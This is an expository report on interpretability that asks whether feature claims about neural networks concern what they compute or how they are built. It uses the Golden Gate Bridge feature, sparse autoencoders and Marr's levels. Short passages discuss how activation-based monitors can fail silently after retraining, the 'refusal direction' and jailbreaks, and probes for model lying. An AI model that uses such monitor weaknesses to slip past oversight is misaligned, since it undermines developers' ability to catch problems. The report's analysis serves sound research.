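# Whether the claim that a neural network has a feature is about what it computes or how it is built

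## What a feature claim is and the two ways to read it

Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work inside, often report that a particular network "has a feature" for some property, such as text in French, a bug in a piece of code or a famous building. This report calls such a statement a feature claim. It can be read functionally, as a claim about what the network computes or what a part of it does, or structurally, as a claim about how the network is built, meaning that certain weights or patterns of activity exist in it. Researchers often mean both, but evidence for one is not always evidence for the other.

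The best-known feature claim comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024), which reported a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic had already released. For 24 hours, Anthropic also let the public talk to a version of the model with that feature turned up. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, mixes the two readings. It describes the feature structurally, as "a specific combination of neurons" that activates at a mention or a picture of the bridge, and functionally, by saying that turning this activity up or down changes the model's behaviour.

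Suppose engineers built a second network that gave the same output as Claude 3 Sonnet on every possible input but had no such combination of neurons. Anyone who thinks the second network still has a Golden Gate Bridge feature takes the claim to be about what the network computes, while anyone who thinks it doesn't takes the claim to be about how the network is built.

### Networks and the tools for looking inside them

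A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. A unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed rule, often one that replaces negative sums with zero (the ReLU). The output is the unit's activation on that input. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments that reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input.

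A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector, which is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. A direction is a line through that space, and researchers may read a feature's value along it. For a layer of two units with activations (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and both units contribute to it. In language models, which predict the next word or piece of a word, researchers often take these readings in the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output.

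Researchers use two tools to work on activations directly. A probe is a small model they train to predict a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from the network's activations. In an intervention, they change the activations to see what effect this has.

Both readings are harder to use when a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two properties, f₁ and f₂, are each either absent (0) or present (1), and a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores both. A positive h indicates the first property and a negative h the second. This works unless both are present, when h is 0, just as it is when neither is. If each property occurs independently on one input in a hundred, this failure happens on one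 input in ten thousand, so rare features can share space with few errors.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing such sharing. It is a separate model that rebuilds each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the directions, and each coefficient f(x) is zero or positive. Training penalises the distance between x and the sum. It also penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. Templeton and colleagues call every entry in the list a feature. Latent is a more neutral word, because an entry in the autoencoder's list may not be a feature of the network. Their largest autoencoder had 33,554,432 latents for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the one for the Golden Gate Bridge was number 31,164,353. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token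 (a word or piece of one). The sums accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

### What the evidence for the bridge feature covers

Templeton and colleagues set out to show that the bridge is reliably present in the text when the latent is active, which they call specificity, and that changing the latent's value changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way.

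To measure specificity, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 of the latent's activations from 0 (text unrelated to the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations all fitted the label well. Weaker ones also occurred on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. To test influence, they clamped the latent, meaning they held it at a chosen value, here ten times its normal maximum. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had chosen the label using only texts where the latent was active, and they intervened where it was inactive, so the label could have failed this test.

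They had more trouble with the converse, how reliably the latent is active when a text is about the bridge. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in various languages, and this latent had the highest average activation of any latent on each version.

An online critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to the name. By Anthropic's own grading, the median text on which the latent is active is irrelevant to the bridge, and the critique estimates by eye that the name fits fewer than a tenth of the activations. As a simple test, it proposes searching a body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the latent's activation at each occurrence. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that weak activations matter little, because the largest ones have the most effect on behaviour. That is a fair defence, but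 it narrows the claim to "strongly active only when the bridge is in the text", since their own data show that the latent is also active on other text.

A feature's label can also be wrong when the rest of the claim is right. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated parts of the work on the open model Llama 3.1. One latent had the automatically generated label "references to coffee", but it was active on the letters "coff" in general, including in "coffin". When they suppressed this latent on a prompt about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote words such as "casket". So the direction existed and its effect on the output matched its activations, even though the label was wrong.

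### Three senses of function

The word "function" can mean what a network computes, what a part of it does, or what that part is for.

The input-output function is the mapping from every possible input to the network's output. If the bridge claim meant only that Claude 3 Sonnet's answers depend in the right way on whether the bridge is under discussion, we could test it by asking the model questions, without looking inside. But we can infer little about the interior from correct answers. In the same report, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs on request, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. They took this as a sign that the model has many features their autoencoder missed. They also allowed that a model may pick out one thing by combining several broader features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York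 City. The model could list the boroughs correctly under either explanation.

Causal role is narrower. It covers what causes an internal state and what that state causes, and interventions are the natural way to study it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the aim as linking components and activation patterns to specific capacities, much as neuroscientists do with brains. Templeton and colleagues examined causes and effects separately for a latent for errors in code. It was active on a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on a typing error in ordinary English. They noted that these observations showed only what the latent responds to. To find its effects, they gave the model correct code and clamped the latent to three times its maximum, and the model produced an error message for a nonexistent bug. When they clamped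 the latent to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

A part's function can also mean what training shaped it to do. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function in this sense, because pumping is why animals have hearts. In a network, the corresponding reason would be that a part lowered the error during training and so remained. Only this sense allows for malfunction, because a part can fail to do what training shaped it to do. Philosophers' accounts of representation seem to need this sense. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defines representations as internal components whose function is to encode information about outside things and so to drive appropriate behaviour, and "appropriate" implies a standard. The clamping experiment is poor evidence of this kind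 of function because it shows what the bridge latent can do at ten times its normal maximum, and training presumably never rewarded the model for calling itself a bridge.

### Two senses of structure

Shi and colleagues note that researchers estimate a trained network's features from its activations or its weights. The two methods correspond to two kinds of structural claim.

A claim about the geometry of activations concerns where the vectors lie over many inputs. Every direction in the space exists trivially, so the claim has to be that vectors lie far out along a particular direction when the text is about the bridge, and near zero along it otherwise. This already includes part of a causal role, since it specifies which inputs produce the state. A purely structural description would give only coordinates, without reference to a bridge. Geometry also includes how directions lie relative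 to one another. Templeton and colleagues found the directions for Alcatraz and the Presidio close to the bridge's direction, and those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away.

A claim about weights concerns which of the fixed numbers that produce these patterns write to the direction and which read from it. One kind of claim can be true while the other is false. Templeton and colleagues suspect that it makes little difference to training which layer holds a feature, so many features are spread over several layers. The residual stream adds the layers' contributions together. An orderly direction in the middle of the network may therefore not come from a single set of weights in any one layer, and a search for "the bridge weights" could find nothing without being evidence against the direction.

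In practice, researchers tend to define a feature by both its structure and its causal role. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. Other definitions are in use, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions, autoencoder entries and the nodes of circuits among the things researchers call features.

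### Why the reading matters in practice

Developers retrain networks and make smaller or cheaper copies of them. A functional claim may carry over to the new network because it has to do much the same job as the old one, but this doesn't guarantee that a structural claim will carry over.

Barez and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses about separately trained networks. Weak universality is the hypothesis that they arrive at similar algorithms, possibly with different internal representations. Strong universality is the hypothesis that the representations also converge. Attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models support the weak version. The strong version has less support, and recent studies have found the results behind it fragile. Barez and colleagues also warn that an intervention that steers one model may fail on another.

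Whether the old directions survive in a compressed copy depends on the method of compression. If engineers only round the weights to fewer digits, the directions probably stay mostly intact. If they train a smaller network to reproduce the larger one's outputs, an old direction may not be defined there, since a list of 8,000 coefficients cannot be applied to a layer of 4,000 units. The smaller network could still recognise the bridge well.

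This does harm when a company relies on a feature to monitor a model. Suppose the company measures the model's activations along one direction while it runs and raises an alarm when the reading is high. The alarm depends on a structural claim about that model. After retraining, the same direction may correspond to something else or to nothing, and the alarm may fail to go off. Tests of the model's answers would not reveal the problem, because the answers could be as good as before.

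Even without retraining, monitoring requires more of a feature than steering does. The critique of the bridge feature gives the code-error latent as an example. This latent is also active on much that is not a code error, so a rule that shut a system down whenever it was active would set off too many false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss real errors. In steering, the researcher sets the latent's value and can set it well above the range where the label is doubtful. A good steering demonstration is therefore only weak evidence that a monitor on the same direction would work.

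Judging a feature claim starts with settling what "feature" refers to and how much the claim asserts. The next step is to place the claim on the three levels of description that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed: what a system computes and why, its representations and steps, and its physical form. It then helps to ask which changes to the weights would leave the claim true. After that, one tests whether the activations contain the information, and in what form, and whether the network uses it. Finally, one can ask what the feature represents and when it is wrong, whether it belongs to the network or is a product of the method that found it, and whether it can be traced in the weights.

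## Working out what "feature" refers to and how much is claimed

The literature has no agreed definition of "feature", as Wattenberg and Viégas note in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024). Depending on the author, a feature may be something in the input, something inside the network, or a job that part of the network does. The same finding can therefore count as a feature in one paper and not in another, even when both papers agree on the facts.

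### The definitions in use

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) discusses three definitions of "feature". The broadest covers any function of the input. A narrower one covers only properties that people can interpret, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. The most abstract covers any property for which a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated neuron.

Many other definitions refer to something inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* recounts that early work on image classifiers, such as Zeiler and Fergus's in 2014, suggested that single neurons encode attributes like "red" or "vertical edge". Researchers then found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and they turned to directions in the space of activations. Directions are the basic units of representation under the linear representation hypothesis, which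 Park and colleagues set out in 2024. Templeton and colleagues (2024) used "feature" for the latents of a sparse autoencoder. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any subspace of the space of activations, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent.

A feature can also be a node in a circuit, which is a set of connected parts that together produce some behaviour. A node takes input from other parts and passes output to others. Wattenberg and Viégas find it most helpful to think of a feature as a unit of data useful for later computation. The definition from Barez and colleagues, quoted earlier, combines prediction with causal relevance.

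The table applies each definition to the sentence "this network has a curve feature", where the network is one that classifies photographs. The last column is this report's own classification.

| A feature is | Source | The sentence then means | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| any function of the input | Elhage and colleagues (2022) | some quantity in the network varies with curves in the photograph | functional, but nearly empty |
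| an interpretable property of the input | Elhage and colleagues (2022) | photographs contain curves and the network detects them | functional |
| what a large enough network would give its own neuron | Elhage and colleagues (2022) | larger networks would have a curve neuron | structural, about other networks |
| a neuron | Zeiler and Fergus (2014) | one particular unit is active on curves | structural |
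| a direction | Park and colleagues (2024) | activation vectors lie far along one direction when there is a curve | structural |
| a subspace | Joshi and colleagues (2026) | some subspace exists, and someone has found that it tracks curves | structural |
| an autoencoder latent | Templeton and colleagues (2024) | a second model, trained on this one's activations, has an entry active on curves | structural |
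| a node in a circuit | Barez and colleagues (2026) | some part receives information about edges and passes on information about curves | mixed |
| a unit of data useful for later computation | Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) | the network stores whether there is a curve, and later layers can use this | functional |
| a structure both predictive and causally relevant | Barez and colleagues (2026) | some structure in the activations tracks curves, and changing it changes what the network does about curves | mixed |

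Some of these claims are much easier to refute than others. Every neuron's activation is a function of the input, so every neuron is a feature under the broadest definition. Under the definition that mentions larger networks, curves could be a feature even if the network being studied had no curve neuron, and finding out would require training other networks. Claims that use Barez and colleagues' definition are easier to refute, because a direction that predicts curves perfectly isn't a feature in their sense if changing it has no effect on behaviour. It would still be a feature in Joshi and colleagues' sense.

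Wattenberg and Viégas add that some features may concern intermediate processing or the output rather than the input. "Reach arm" in an animal's nervous system would be an output feature. Researchers often interpret a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is active, so they can easily mistake an output feature for an input feature.

### Vehicle and content

The philosopher Iwan Williams, in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), traces much of the confusion to authors who use "feature" sometimes for something inside the network and sometimes for a property of the input. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "Early layers contain features like edge or curve detectors", which puts features inside the network, but they also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are in the photograph. Elhage and colleagues mostly mean properties of the input, but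 at one point they call curve detectors a feature.

Philosophers of mind have separate words for the two senses. The vehicle is the internal state that represents something, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. A curve detector is a vehicle whose content is presumably a curve. Shi and colleagues make a similar separation when they write a layer's activation vector as h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where each w is a direction and each f is the value of a property, such as "mentions a dog", for the current input.

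A claim about a feature can be right about its content and wrong about its vehicle, or the reverse. Suppose a researcher says that a certain neuron is the network's dog feature. If the neuron responds to anything fluffy, the researcher has found a vehicle but got its content wrong. (Philosophers disagree about what determines content.) If the network does represent dogs, but with other neurons, the researcher is right about the content and wrong about the vehicle. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams et al.) gives examples of both kinds of question. One question about content is whether language models represent facts about real things or only how words are distributed. A question about vehicles is how the vehicles for objects and properties combine into a vehicle for a whole fact.

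Vehicles and contents don't always pair off neatly. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a hypothetical layer that adds information about the previous token to the vector for the current one:

t′ = t + As

Here t is the current token's vector, s is the previous token's, and A is a matrix that changes the direction of vectors. If v was the direction for toxic text before this layer, afterwards v indicates that the current token is toxic and Av indicates that the previous one was. A sparse autoencoder would probably list both. "The toxicity feature" could mean either direction, or their sum, which a probe trained on many tokens might find. The best direction for making the model less toxic might be a different mixture of the two, because they can affect the next word differently.

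Some vehicles may also have no fixed content. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found evidence that language models mark two tokens as belonging together by giving them similar vectors in a special subspace. Only whether the vectors match matters, so they could be effectively random from one text to the next, as Wattenberg and Viégas point out.

One reader of Williams's post replied that the ambiguity between vehicle and content is fairly harmless, and that it is more important to distinguish between features researchers find through local statistics and features they find through effects on the whole computation. This is close to the distinction between structural and functional claims. The distinction between vehicle and content doesn't capture it, because researchers can identify a vehicle in either way.

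### Content without a vehicle

The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard the designer of a chess program say of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But Dennett reported that nothing in the program amounted to "I should get my queen out early". The program therefore has a "queen out early" feature if the claim is about how it plays, but not if the claim is about its parts.

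Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, explains how this could happen. He first sets aside an uninteresting case, in which the code has no explicit reference to the queen but the running program builds the goal "deploy the queen" from a general rule about its highest-rated piece. That goal is still a vehicle. He then describes three ways in which there might be no vehicle.

- **The order of the steps.** The program considers its lowest-rated pieces first and moves on if it finds nothing good enough. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, so it reaches the queen too soon.
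- **The surroundings.** The program uses weak tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents reply in ways that force the queen out. In the same way, "two lefts, then a right" can lead someone to a house without containing its address.
- **A rule that the program executes.** The code contains the instruction to deploy the queen early, but the program never represents this rule as something it could reason from or revise. Cummins compares it to a rubber band, which stretches when pulled without representing any rule about stretching.

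An interpretability researcher would find something different in each case. A rule that the network merely executes would presumably be in the weights and need not appear in the activations. Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* that contents stored in weights should be distinguished from the contents of activation vectors. If the tendency came from the opponents' replies, it would disappear against opponents who played differently, and the researcher could not find it by searching the network alone.

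Probe results are hardest to interpret when information is implicit in the order of a system's steps. Cummins's example is a fault-diagnosis program that checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. Once it reaches the capacitors, its state carries the information that the power supply works, though it stores no such statement. A probe for "the power supply works" could succeed on a system like this without identifying a structure dedicated to representing that fact.

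### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, then on Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, applied Dennett's ideas to neural networks in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak version, which Smith considers well supported, some or many of the features that networks use are directions. In the strong version, all or nearly all of them are. Many researchers also assume that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Together with the strong version, this implies that a long enough list of labelled directions would describe everything the network does. Some researchers have hoped to make models safe by listing all their features and checking each one, which makes little sense unless something like this is true.

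Smith's main objection is that representation can be tacit. A tacit representation is only a complex disposition to behave in the right way, whereas an explicit one is a distinct part of the system that stands for something, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a sum of money. A network that looked up the rule for moving a knight would still have to apply it, and if that meant looking up another rule, the lookups would never end. At some point the network must do the right thing without looking up a rule, and a collection of circuits and rules of thumb could do so without any direction that represents how knights move.

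This weakens Templeton and colleagues' inference that their autoencoder had missed features for some London boroughs, because the inference holds only if a network has to store such facts explicitly.

Smith also doubts that every direction has a meaning that can be stated on its own. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which corresponds to nothing in the input or output and makes sense only to someone who understands the program. Williams defines content as something external to the model, so the counter has no content by that definition, even if the network uses it constantly.

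In the comments, one reader pointed out that we may be unable to tell whether the strong version is false or whether it is true of features that people can't interpret. Smith answered that the two assumptions are logically independent but agreed that the strong version is hard to test on its own. Stronger versions seem to imply that well-tuned autoencoders would converge on a set of true features, but Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

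Another reader expected directions because when a network has to decide between two options, a single direction runs perpendicular to the boundary between them. Smith thought the best evidence for directions was that researchers had found many robust examples. A third reader rejected the idea of tacit representation, arguing that all computation involves representation and that representation varies only in strength.

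In the exchange most useful for judging feature claims, a reader suggested defining "tacit" by a mathematical measure of how hard a function is to learn. Smith replied that this measures the task, whereas being explicit or tacit is a property of the implementation. One program might rank chess moves by a rule, another by searching ahead and a third with a neural network, and all three could play equally well. So no test of the input-output function could settle whether a representation is explicit.

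Smith argues persuasively against the strong version, but mostly shows that tacit representation is possible, not how common it is in trained networks. Reviewing the evidence two years later, Barez and colleagues list several kinds of representation that don't fit the linear representation hypothesis, and conclude that it is a useful approximation in some settings. Failing to find a direction for something is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

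### How much the claim asserts

Two researchers who agree that a feature is a direction can still claim very different things about it. Shi and colleagues distinguish six strengths of claim. The last column, which classifies these as structural or functional, is again this report's own.

| Strength | What has to be true | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | some decoder predicts the property better with the activations than without them | mainly structural |
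| Accessibility | a decoder of a stated kind recovers the property's value to a stated accuracy | mainly structural |
| Identification | one can recover the feature's direction itself from samples of activations, apart from its order in the list, sign and scale | mainly structural |
| Functional substitution | the network behaves as before when a reconstruction replaces the activations | mainly functional |
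| Causal deployment | an intervention on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | mixed |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | the account correctly predicts the results of changes that nobody used in building it | mixed |

The "stated kind" of decoder in an accessibility claim makes a real difference. Shi and colleagues measure accuracy by

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the property)

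so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Take the earlier example of h = f₁ − f₂, with each property present on one input in a hundred. A decoder that replaces negative numbers with zero gets an R² of about 0.99 for each property, while the best linear decoder gets 0.5, however rare the properties are. "The first property is accessible with an R² of at least 0.95" is therefore true for one kind of decoder and false for the other, with the same activations.

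Functional substitution is mainly about what the network computes, because any replacement that preserves the behaviour will do. It also concerns a whole list of features at once, so it can't show that the curve feature in particular is real. Causal deployment is about both what the network computes and how it is built, because it assigns a causal role to a particular structure and specifies the route by which the effect travels.

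An author has to give separate evidence for each of the six strengths of claim, because establishing a stronger one does not establish the weaker ones. Shi and colleagues note that one may be able to read off a feature's value without being able to identify its direction, and that a good substitute for the activations need not reproduce the original computation. An intervention can also succeed along a direction that would make a poor probe.

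### Three published claims, restated

Anthropic said that Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Spelled out, the claim is that one latent of an autoencoder trained on the model's middle layer is strongly active almost only when the bridge is in the text or picture, and that setting it to ten times its normal maximum makes the model talk about the bridge. The vehicle is the latent's direction and the content is the bridge. The evidence supports representation and part of causal deployment, since it shows an effect on behaviour but not the pathway. It doesn't support identification. Joshi and colleagues observe that the set of directions a sparse autoencoder finds reconstructs the activations well but isn't necessarily unique, and another training run may give different latents.

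Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction in the residual stream that can steer a language model towards or away from refusing a request. People now call it "the refusal direction". A more careful claim would be that, in the models tested, changing the activations along this direction changes how often the model refuses the prompts tested. The content here is a property of the output, and the claim again covers only part of causal deployment. It also avoids the word "the", since Barez and colleagues warn that refusal may involve other, unidentified structures across several layers. Joshi and colleagues add that such an experiment doesn't show that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

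The title of a 2023 paper by Azaria and Mitchell, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, needs the most rewriting. They trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement in the input was true. A fair restatement is that, on the statements tested, a probe can predict from the activations whether a statement is true. The vehicle is some pattern in the activations, and the content is truth or something that correlated with truth in those statements. This is a claim of representation, or of accessibility if we add the kind of probe and its accuracy.

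"Knows" and "lying" require much more. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* explains that lying usually means making a false statement that one doesn't believe, so a model would need beliefs in order to lie. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes generalised poorly, and argued that a state isn't a belief unless the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark (2024) responded with new datasets and with interventions on the activations, which moved the claim towards one about what the model causally uses.

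## Placing the claim on Marr's three levels

The three claims above concern both what a model does and what happens inside it. Marr (1982) introduced three levels of description to separate such matters. A feature claim is easier to test once we know which level it belongs to, but researchers who apply the levels to neural networks disagree about where feature claims belong.

### The cash register

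Marr's example is the cash register at a supermarket checkout. The top level, computational theory, covers what the machine does and why. What it does is add: it maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, such as (3, 4) to 7. This holds whether it stores the numbers as decimal, binary or Roman numerals. To explain why it adds and doesn't, say, multiply, Marr points to what shoppers expect of a bill:

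- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price alone.
- The order in which goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
- Paying for the goods in two separate piles makes no difference either.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

These four conditions do not quite define addition, though Marr writes that they do, because the cube root of x³ + y³ also satisfies them. For prices in whole pence, they do define it if we add the condition that n items at a penny each cost n pence.

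The second level, representation and algorithm, covers how the machine carries out the computation. A cash register needs a way to represent numbers and a procedure for adding them. It might use decimal digits, add the rightmost ones first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. The third level is the physical device that runs the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the transistors in a cash register. Marr also mentions an unbeatable noughts-and-crosses player that two engineers built from a wooden construction toy.

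Marr's top level covers both what a system computes and why, but people who apply the scheme to neural networks often shorten it to "what the network computes". Marr puts representation on the second level, but these people also tend to treat anything inside the network as implementation. Marr defines a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with rules for how it does so. For example, thirty-seven is 37 in decimal and 100101 in binary. Decimal makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, while binary makes it easy to see whether it is a power of two. Similarly, the two networks imagined in the first section give the same outputs, but only one has a bridge direction, so they would differ at the second level.

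Neither "functional" nor "structural" corresponds to a single level. A claim about the input-output function belongs at the top level. A claim about what training shaped a part to do draws on the question of why the computation is done, which Marr also puts at that level. A claim about causal role belongs at the middle level because it describes a step between input and output. A claim about activations also belongs there if the point is that they hold information in a certain format. Someone who says that a network has a bridge feature usually means that it represents the bridge, so the claim belongs at the middle level by default.

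The levels also affect what counts as evidence. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception counted against the first and supported the second, though both had the same computational theory. Behaviour can therefore be evidence about the algorithmic level as well as the computational one, provided that the rival algorithms make different mistakes, as they tend to do under strain.

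### Rival placings on a neural network

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use Marr's levels to sort the methods of neuroscience and interpretability, and they illustrate each level with a claim about grammar. The claim "This model is capable of completing grammatically correct sentences" is computational. The claim that the model finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural and picks the matching verb is algorithmic. They place the claim that a certain set of neurons encodes whether the subject is singular or plural at the implementation level.

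That last claim is a typical feature claim, and they put it a level lower than Marr's definition of representation suggests. They also sort evidence by method, with decoding, which includes probes, under the algorithmic level, and measurements of what a neuron responds to and causal manipulations under implementation. A probe for the bridge and an experiment that clamps the bridge latent would then belong to different levels, even if both concerned the same direction. Their research questions about deception separate the levels more usefully. How a model represents the true state of the world is an algorithmic question, and whether that representation is in one place or spread through the network is an implementation question.

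Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, treat neurons, circuits and larger modules as finer and coarser divisions of the implementation. Describing a network by directions in activation space instead of neurons changes the division but stays at the implementation level. The algorithmic level consists of basic operations and representations, which researchers then try to match with parts of the network. On this view, saying that a network has a feature asserts a match between the two levels, so researchers have to describe both the representation and the part of the network that matches it. Vilas and colleagues criticise many studies for going no further than finding a part with a causal effect on behaviour. They cite work on a GPT model in which finding the layers that carried a fact did little to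 help researchers edit it.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* places mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks, at the algorithmic level. It treats a circuit as a chain of operations on features, so a bridge feature is an input or output of a step in the algorithm. Describing a language model as a next-token predictor, or as a long series of matrix multiplications, is accurate but doesn't explain how it does any particular task.

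*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) places those multiplications by the weights, and the chips that carry them out, at the implementation level. Every network has what the paper calls a straightforward explanation at this level, which consists of running the network f on an input x and recording each intermediate result up to the output y. This trace is a formal proof that f(x) = y, but it explains almost nothing. If "has a bridge feature" meant only that certain numbers appear in the trace, the claim would be true but uninteresting.

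Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an algorithmic explanation whose intermediate states closely match the network's activations at every layer, over a stated set of inputs. Matching the outputs isn't enough. An algorithmic claim in their sense therefore depends on the network's internal structure, even though it doesn't describe the chips the network runs on.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that without interpreting a trained network, we can say only that its activation vectors are the representations and its forward pass, the run from input to output, is the algorithm. They too consider this description trivial, but they place it on the middle level. So a description's level doesn't determine whether it is informative. Davies and Khakzar divide the useful work into semantic interpretation,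 which identifies what a network represents and uses, and algorithmic interpretation, which identifies the operations it performs. Most feature claims are semantic.

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal 2022 note by Olah, places the weights differently. It compares a network to a compiled program, the machine instructions a computer runs. The weights are the program, and the architecture is the machine that runs it. The activations are the machine's memory, and a neuron or direction is a variable held there. Someone who reverse-engineers ordinary software has no variable names and must work out how the memory divides into variables and what each one represents. Olah considers this arguably the central task for neural networks too.

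Olah doesn't mention Marr, but on this analogy the weights can't belong to the implementation level, because they specify the procedure that the architecture and chips carry out. Saying that a network has a feature then means that the program has a variable for something.

The table sets these placings side by side. The last column is this report's own inference.

| Source | Middle level | Lowest level | "The network has a bridge feature" |
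|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | formats and processing steps | neurons, circuits and their locations | implementation if it picks out neurons, algorithmic if it concerns how the network represents the bridge |
| Vilas and colleagues | basic operations and representations | neurons, circuits, directions | a match between the two levels |
| *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* | features and circuits | engineering details | algorithmic |
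| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | computations over representations | multiplication by the weights, and chips | algorithmic, if it adds something to the trace |
| Olah | the weights as program, directions as variables | the architecture as machine | algorithmic: the program has a variable for the bridge |

An earlier version of Marr's scheme removes much of the disagreement about weights. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) lists four levels, including one between the algorithm and the hardware at which an algorithm "is committed to particular mechanisms". Weights fit well at this level because they are more specific than an algorithm, since different weights might carry out the same one, and more abstract than hardware, since the same weights run on many kinds of chip. Anyone who uses only three levels has to assign weights to either the algorithm or the hardware,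 and should therefore specify whether a claim about weights concerns the procedure they carry out or their particular values.

### The dispute of 1985 to 1988

Psychologists argued about much the same question decades earlier. In *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (1985), McClelland and Rumelhart modelled memory as a large set of simple units that excite and inhibit one another through adjustable connections, with no single unit storing a memory. Donald Broadbent replied in *A question of levels* (1985). According to McClelland and Rumelhart, he granted that memory is probably distributed in this way but held that psychological evidence had no bearing on whether it is, because distribution was a fact about implementation and psychology was properly concerned with the computational level.

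In *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) answered that Broadbent had left out Marr's middle level, the algorithmic one. Their model specified how a system represents information and how it stores and retrieves it, so it competed with other psychological theories rather than describing the hardware beneath them. Broadbent had also argued that a system with localised storage can compute anything a distributed one can. They replied that two sorting procedures can produce the same list even though one becomes far slower than the other as the list grows, and that psychologists care about such differences.

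This answer also applies to feature claims. Sorting every claim into "what the network computes" or "how it is built" in effect adopts Broadbent's two levels. The claim that a network represents the bridge by a pattern over many units fits neither category well, because it describes how the network computes.

Some colleagues of Rumelhart and McClelland made a subtler objection. They suggested that the distributed model might be like assembly code, which is close to the machine's own instructions, and the older theories like the same program in Pascal, a more readable language. It would then be simpler to work in Pascal. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that the two versions are sure to correspond exactly only when a compiler has produced one from the other. A program written directly in assembly code may have no matching Pascal program. Science has no compiler to guarantee a match between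 its higher and lower descriptions.

They preferred a comparison with physics, where Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum theory and fails in known circumstances. In one older theory, words had their own detectors, called logogens, so using the theory meant deciding whether a word had one logogen or three. They wrote that a distributed model could have the functional equivalent of half a logogen. It may be a similar mistake to ask exactly how many bridge features a network has.

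Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, placed such networks on their own level, below familiar concepts and above neurons. The connection strengths "play the role of the program", as they do in Olah's analogy. Concepts correspond to patterns over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. In a model of English past tenses, the word "go" was a pattern over many fine-grained features of sound. Smolensky held that exact laws exist only for the units, and that any description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. He therefore rejected the view that networks merely implement symbolic programs, and accepted that an exact symbolic program for the same behaviour would defeat his approach.

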